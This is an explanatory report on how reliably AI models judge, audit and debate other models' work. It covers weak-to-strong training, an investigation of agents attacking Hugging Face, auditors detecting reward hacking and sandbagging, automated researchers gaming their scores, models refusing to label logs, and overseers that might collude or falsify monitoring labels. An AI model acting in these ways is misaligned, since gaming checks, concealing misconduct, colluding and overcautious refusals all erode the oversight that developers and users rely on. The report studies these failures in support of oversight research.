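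Mistakes about a whole kind of question spread much further. At the judges' default setting, students never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. One judge then accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% chance and rejected it. In the 750 training questions, the student, a Llama model, had correctly named the capitals of 12 former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former states whose capitals it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had said so before.

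Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying another set of verdicts, made by a judge at a more lenient setting, and changing only the 12 about former capitals. The student refused 5% of the known former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges shared the doubt. Students trained on that vote refused 85% or 95% of these capitals, depending on the student.

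Unlike Wang and Zhou's students, these students did not carry wrongly accepted answers over to new questions, possibly because they wrote only a few words, while the mathematics models wrote out working that could become more persuasive in general. However, Yue and Vance found that a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Their training also penalized students for moving far from the original model. Without that penalty, accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

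### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

The most hopeful evidence about imperfect supervisors comes from weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their supervisor was a small model already trained for the task. To see what the larger student could achieve, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The result is often given as the share of the performance gap recovered:

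(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes do not reduce the student's performance. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap with only a GPT-2-level supervisor.

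Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 language tasks. The table shows the average results.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right | 89.2% |

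By these averages, the student recovered a little under half of the gap. It gained more on tasks where it and the supervisor had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A supervisor that differs from the student can pass on knowledge that the student lacks. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong when trained on correct labels.

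The student also avoided many of its supervisor's errors. When the supervisor got a question wrong but a student trained on correct labels got it right, the weakly supervised student was right 72% of the time. It got the other 28% wrong, which suggests that it learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Which of a supervisor's mistakes a student model inherits depends on what the student can learn. If the supervisor mislabels film reviews at random, the student has no pattern to pick up and may learn the true rule instead. If it labels every sarcastic review as positive, a student that can recognize sarcasm can learn that error perfectly. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that simple students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels inherit the part of the supervisor's error that they can represent and filter out the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors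 have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but their student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, so the most accurate supervisor doesn't always train the best student.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data cannot generally show which supervisor is best for a student, but that a limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on the supervisors, not on the student's size. Their proofs don't cover the full retraining of a neural network, where the student's response to its labels is more complicated.

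Better training methods may reduce the performance lost to weak supervision. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models in seven days. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But the gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Measuring the recovered gap also requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have for tasks that nobody can grade reliably.

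### When a similar judge still helps

A judge similar to the model it grades can still be useful if it rejects enough wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by having a model generate answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's original accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the model's accuracy to about 86%. A more lenient judge that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones raises it only to 75%, even though both judges are right 80% of the time.

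Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine kinds of task. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. As models became better at solving problems, they also became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family. One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

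Mathematical and logical tasks gained most from checking, and some of them are much easier to check than to solve. Filling in a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. A judge can find a mistake in the grid even if it would have made the same mistake while solving the puzzle. Checking an obscure date from memory is no easier than recalling it, because the judge needs the same knowledge that the first model lacked.

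Zhou required a judge to write down its own solution before using the answer it was grading. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This worked even though the same model had written the answers, because it could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. In programming, the method improved the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong.

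A model can even supervise itself if the task only requires it to use its own uncertainty. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question before training began. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. The method worked less well when a model was consistently wrong. On one set of questions, a Qwen model's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 agreed, so the usual threshold of 20 rewarded many errors. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed the problem, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to choose it.

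## How reliable are models at investigating and reviewing other models' work?

A model investigating other models' work has to decide where to look, work out what happened and judge how much it matters, whereas a model grading a mathematics answer only has to look for a mistake in one short text. Usually nobody can tell afterwards whether the investigator's account was right. The most detailed public record of models doing this work comes from the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

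### The Hugging Face investigation

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times between late July and mid-August to find out what the agents had done and why, how they had worked together, and whether they had concealed anything. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so none of the three could have read even one of these in full in six days.

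The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This model had itself taken part in the attack, and METR estimated that it accounted for about 5% of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since shut down and the investigators could not query.

For each of twelve behaviors, such as deceiving humans, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces, listed the most relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Another instance of the model, working as an agent, then read the top-rated entries and a sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked this work, but the write-ups were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. People also mostly read passages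 that a model had selected, so they were unlikely to see anything it had missed.

The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed all the falsified passages in the transcripts. A later search aimed at those passages found them in 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

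At one stage, the analysts tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them and succeeded with three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

The analysts did well on two tasks where the investigators could check the answers against the record instead of relying on the analysts' judgment. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the analysts helped build a method for estimating them from moments when an agent saw a clock. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the method was less reliable where known times were sparse. With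 the final set of transcripts, the analysts also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them.

### When the analyst adopts the agent's viewpoint

Judgment mattered much more for questions about motive and deception. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying without question. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as something harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this behavior was malicious and deceptive.

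The investigators then had a second analyst review the same behavior. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. But the other agents were taking part in the same attack and had no authority to approve anything, so the second review made the account less accurate. This one anecdote doesn't establish how often a second analyst makes things worse, but another instance of the same model is a poor second checker because it tends to repeat the first one's errors.

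This weakness bears on one of the investigation's main findings, that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seemed to reason only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. That finding rests largely on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and an analyst that reads agents charitably would tend to reach it even if it were false. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, and their dedicated monitoring had found nothing notable, though it was still under way. The investigators also worried that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

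The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. The model had knowingly cooperated with other agents in unauthorized activity, and reading about that activity might have made it more inclined to collude with those agents. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have detected any.

Even so, METR thinks a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. It would be wrong to compare the analysts only with patient human readers, because no such readers were available.

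 The realistic alternative was a handful of transcripts chosen almost blindly, which would have missed anything that only a few agents did.

### Testing auditors on labeled transcripts

Nobody knows the full error rate of the Hugging Face analysts, because no answer key exists for that incident. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used logs that METR had collected of frontier models working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labeled a subset of the logs for misbehavior, and these labels served as an answer key. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

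They looked at two kinds of misbehavior. In reward hacking, an agent cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do, for instance because it expects a penalty for having dangerous skills.

An auditor that flags runs on weaker evidence will catch more misbehavior but also flag more innocent runs, so auditors have to be compared at the same false alarm rate. When auditors flagged 5% of innocent runs, the strongest ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the easier cases, every auditor flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3 had altered the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and had explained this in its written reasoning.

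The sandbagging figure may be optimistic for models that hide their abilities without being told to. Researchers typically produced the examples behind it by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models to closely imitate weaker ones. These models gave no obvious hints that they were sandbagging, and prompts meant to make them admit it did not work reliably. Probes of the models' internal activity were more promising.

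Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem when safety filters interfered with their analysts, until OpenAI supplied a version without the filters. An overseer trained to avoid dangerous material may be unable to examine the cases that most need review.

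### Why most alarms can be false

A 5% false alarm rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how common misbehavior is. Suppose an auditor with 80% detection reviews 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. It catches 80 of the bad runs and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent runs, which is 495. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about one in seven, are real. In general, if a share b of runs are bad, the auditor detects a share d of them, and it flags a share f of innocent runs, then

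share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The table applies this to 10,000 runs with the same auditor.

| Bad runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |

If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, the 575 alarms in the middle row will take about 36 working days, and the person will find nothing wrong in six out of seven cases. This assumes the person judges every flagged run correctly, which human reviewers don't always do.

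A developer could reduce the workload by having a second auditor review every run and escalating only those that both flag. If the second auditor is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, the two would jointly flag about 64 bad runs and 25 innocent ones, so 72% of the alarms would be real. With an error correlation of 0.3, they would jointly flag about 69 bad runs and 166 innocent ones, and only 29% of the alarms would be real. Hall and Thompson do not report how strongly their auditors' errors correlate, so the benefit of a second auditor on these transcripts is unknown.

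Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is. The estimate works by subtracting the expected false alarms:

estimated share of bad runs = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

With 575 alarms in 10,000 runs, this gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. But when misbehavior is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor's false alarm rate on these runs were actually 4%, the same 575 alarms would mean that 2.3% of the runs were bad, and if it were 5.75%, that none were. When a fifth of all runs are bad, the same one-point error changes the estimate only from 20% to about 21%. The method therefore suits common problems much better than rare and serious ones.

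Detection rates can vary widely between tests of the same monitor. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test cases. A developer who had only the easiest set would have concluded that the monitor was close to perfect.

Training can improve an auditor but can also teach it to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded a model for investigations that uncovered concerning behavior, and then for correctly finding behaviors they had planted in other models. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite bias and tended to excuse the agents it studied.

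Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases contained no planted behavior. Including those cases was necessary to keep false alarms low. After this training, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm on models with no planted behavior. However, the researchers knew the correct answers because the behaviors were planted, and they note other work in which auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

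### Research that a test can score

Developers also want models to do safety research, which means proposing ideas, running experiments and judging the results. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong training, the Claude agents had a single number to improve, and some looked for ways to raise it without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor, whose use the experiment was meant to study. Another ran pieces of code to get the answers that the model was supposed to predict. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

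In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour and receive a score. On each of three to five safety tests, the researchers measured

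share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two tests, closing half of each gap gives a score of 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives 0.3.

For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

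Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. The treated models may also have lost some ability. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost abilities could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

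The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, by the monitor's count. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. But Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed the agents' code and confirmed the cheating, was also the model doing the research. Any trick that it failed to recognize as cheating would be missing from the count. The unseen tests offer better protection because they do not depend on the monitor detecting the cheating.

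In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, close to the 72% that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. Developers may eventually rely on this arrangement, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. The trial is weaker evidence than the main experiment, however, because Sonnet 5 had been improving its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

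### Research that needs judgment

Models do much worse when they have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final answer key covers 92 pairs and uses only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the key 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points because the set is small, so its score is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

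The answer key is based on researchers' preferences, and some of the proposals they preferred might fail in practice. A misjudgment common among safety researchers would count as correct, which favors human judges, as in the comparison of human and model panels described earlier. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark therefore shows that models disagree with experts, but not which of them would pick more successful projects.

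The agents in the August experiment could succeed without good judgment because a test identified which of their ideas worked. If only 2% of an agent's ideas work, there is a 95% chance that at least one in a set of 150 does, and a reliable test will find it. If the test were replaced with a judge that approves 60% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones, and three of the 150 ideas were good, the judge would approve about two good ideas and 59 bad ones. Trying more ideas would then leave more for someone to check. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of 1,099 real research proposals to measure this kind of judgment, warn that without a reliable first filter, autonomous agents could scale flawed methods.

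Based on its April experiment, Anthropic similarly suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. Tests cannot remove that bottleneck entirely, because people have to know about a failure before they can write a test for it. If a more capable model misbehaved in a new way, the automated researchers would have no test score to improve.

Developers may first learn of such misbehavior by monitoring models at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical, and reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

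### Honest error and collusion

In most of the failures described so far, the overseer missed a problem it would have objected to. An overseer might also recognize misconduct and stay silent, which is collusion if it does so to help the system it is supposed to check. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of four case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, describes frontier models deliberately falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

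An overseer model can wrongly approve something through honest error or through collusion, and the record can look the same in both cases. Honest errors are most common where the material is difficult or misleading, so a developer can estimate their frequency with realistic test cases. But a colluding overseer could pass every test it recognized as a test and fail only when the misconduct was real. Measuring error correlations on ordinary questions would not reveal this. The usual remedies for shared error may not help either, because a better-trained overseer could still choose not to report what it finds.

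GPT-5.6 Sol may have given a lenient account of the malicious code change because the transcript presented events through the agent's own reasoning, and the model accepted that reasoning. Or it may have favored a system like itself, as judge models do when they grade similar models, or meant to mislead. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving analyst models the same actions with the agent's reasoning removed. If the verdicts became harsher, the reasoning had probably been swaying them. Milder verdicts for AI agents than for human hackers who did the same things would suggest favoritism. It would still be hard to prove that a model meant to mislead.

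Incentives matter for deliberate misconduct in a way that they don't for honest error, since a model can't be deterred from a mistake that it doesn't know it is making. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply the economics of law enforcement to this problem. In its simplest form, the argument is that an audit deters misconduct if

chance of an audit × chance that the evidence survives × penalty > gain from misconduct

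If an agent gains 1 point by cheating, audits cover 1% of runs and the evidence always survives, any penalty above 100 points is enough to deter it. Fines for people are limited by what they can pay, but a developer can make the penalties in a model's training as large as it likes. Rare audits can therefore work if the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will audit.

If the agent can erase the evidence, the second factor falls toward zero and no penalty is large enough to deter misconduct. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden, because agents that still misbehave have more reason to conceal what they do. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents changed their behavior because they expected a check, but much of the change was an effort to defeat it. For such cases, Gans and Holden recommend reducing what an agent gains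 from misconduct, for example by giving it credit for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible, and making concealment harder or leaving fewer ways to do it.

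## Can debate and other scalable oversight methods correct for shared errors?

Audits and penalties work only if the overseer can recognize a problem. Researchers develop scalable oversight methods to give a weaker overseer that ability. A judge who could never find the flaw in a fifty-page proof may still confirm it once someone points to the line where it occurs. This requires both a participant who can find the error and a judge who can check it. If all the models involved share the error, none of them may find it.

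### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and it has become the best-known of these methods. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers choose a question with a known answer and assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument.
3. Over several rounds, each reads the other's earlier arguments and replies.
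4. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. The researchers compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy under some other arrangement.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compared debate with letting the judge answer the question directly.

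Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. This requires the opponent to recognize the false claim and the judge to understand the objection. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, which would produce a stalemate.

Most experiments let the debaters argue in ordinary prose. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of debate. Theorists have also designed stricter formats to guard against obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but very hard for a judge to evaluate. Even supporters think debate needs outside help. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and "good human input" among the requirements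 for a safe system.

### When the participants share a false belief

Suppose a model approves a program because it wrongly believes that one of the program's functions rejects negative numbers. How much a debate can help depends on who else believes this.

| Who holds the false belief | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One debater | The other debater points out the mistake, and the judge can check it |
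| Both debaters | An opponent that is free to agree raises no objection, and one that must object will probably attack something else |
| One debater and the judge | The other debater must first change the judge's mind |
| Both debaters and the judge | The function never comes up |

If the model makes 100 errors of this kind and its opponent shares 40 of them, the opponent can dispute at most 60. A better judge will settle more of those 60 correctly, but extra rounds won't help with the other 40 unless they help someone discover the mistake.

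Debate experiments that assign answers to the debaters largely leave out the case in which both debaters are wrong. The researchers know the right answer and have one debater defend it, even if that model would never have suggested it. A developer overseeing a system on a question nobody can answer cannot assign the right answer to a debater.

Exchanging opinions does not by itself bring models closer to the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which each debater gives each possible answer a number of points, picks an answer at random in proportion to those points, and then adds a point for each answer the other debaters picked. Suppose three debaters each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The other two debaters' answers will add, on average, 1.2 points to the right answer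 and 0.8 to the wrong one. Each debater then has an average of 4.2 points out of 7 for the right answer, so the expected chance of answering correctly is still 60%.

To do better, the debaters have to examine the arguments as well as count them. Suppose each debater adds one more point for the answer it judges right after examining them. If that judgment is right 80% of the time, expected support for the right answer rises to 5 points out of 8, or 62.5%. If a shared misconception makes it right only 40% of the time, expected support falls to 57.5%. *Learning from Self-Debate* proposes training models so that their private criticism favors the truth.

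Some experiments that researchers call debates have no judge. Several models discuss a question and then vote, and the discussion can remove whatever independence their answers had. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents either debated or reflected separately for the same number of rounds. After debate, all three agreed on a wrong answer more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when they corrected their own work in isolation than when they debated. On one set of mathematics problems, agents using the Ministral model abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the other agents' reasoning.

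*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but the final step did not select it. A better voting rule would not have fixed most of these failures. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion does harm.

### People and models as judges

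*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one defending each statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

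About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will tend to accept false statements about how the United States regulated them. Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

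The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the final accuracy was modest, since guessing between two statements gives 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterward, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The debate group started lower than the consultancy group, so part of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. After the two treatments, the groups were only about nine points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

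When the researchers asked a different group about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58%, close to the main result but not significantly better than guessing. Among people who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. They made up only 28% of the sample, so a developer who kept only their judgments would need another way to settle most questions.

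Model judges started from a very different position. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not give them any belief to hold.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

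People improved more, but every proprietary model in the table was far more accurate than people both before and after the debate. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which left debate little to add. The results therefore don't justify replacing these models with untrained people on questions of this kind, but they do suggest that a model judge that is accurate on its own may become less accurate after reading persuasive arguments for both sides.

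To study false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold them. Debate made some of these judges more accurate and others less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. The instructions asked each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction. Debate could affect a misconception learned in training differently.

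The study has other limits. No outside experts checked the statements, and the questions were hard because the topics were obscure, not because they required long reasoning. The human judges were online volunteers with no strong stake in the topics. People's existing opinions may matter more in other settings, and *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, treats them as a challenge for scalable oversight in general.

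### Juries and systematic errors

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a debater can predict them. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of claims. If those mistakes are random, a dishonest debater can't plan to exploit them. But if the judge is always wrong about conditional probability, a debater that can steer the argument to such claims will win every time, even though the judge's average accuracy is 90%.

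According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. To fool a jury of nine, a debater would need a claim that misleads at least five members. This is much harder than fooling a single judge if the jurors have different blind spots, but no harder if they all have the same ones.

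Voting worked well among people. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual judgments and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

None of the voting or consensus methods significantly improved the accuracy of model juries, and seven judges did no better than three. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. Most of that drop came from juries in which two of the three judges had started with the correct general belief.

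In mixed juries of seven judges from several model families, the judges' individual accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion, while in juries of seven copies of the same model it fell from 51% to 48%. The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time, compared with 11% and 28% for minority judges in the mixed juries. But the judges in the mixed juries were also instructed to take on different demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

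Other studies of model juries also give little reason to expect large gains from voting, because their judges, like those on the nine-judge panel described earlier, made many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the top judges shared most of their mistakes, so its best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), copies of a Qwen3 judge had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, and mixing model families did not make the errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that significantly beat its best member on any of their test sets.

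Carro and colleagues used fixed statements in their debate experiment, so the results show how judges perform on average. A debater trained to look for a jury's weak points could mislead the jury considerably more.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

Debate has worked most clearly when a debater can show the judge something new. In some early experiments, only the debaters could see the text that the questions were about, and they could quote it to the judge. Results are weaker when the judge can already see all the evidence. In 2024, Kenton's group found that debate in this setting did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

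*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps in this harder setting. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same team, later added mathematics to the original logic and programming tasks. The table shows how much more accurate the judge was after a debate than after consultancy.

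| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 10.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 7.6 points |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Mathematics | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Mathematics | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 1.5 points (not significant) |
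| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | 0.6 points (not significant) |

In the original experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of such verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic took part, summarizing the two sides instead.

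Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, so nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. Adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer did not close the gap on the programming tasks either.

In these results, the value of debate depended heavily on the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up classifying answers about as well as the critic did. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labeled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behavior was "rubber stamping". If so, a developer who distrusts the critic gains little by adding a trusted judge.

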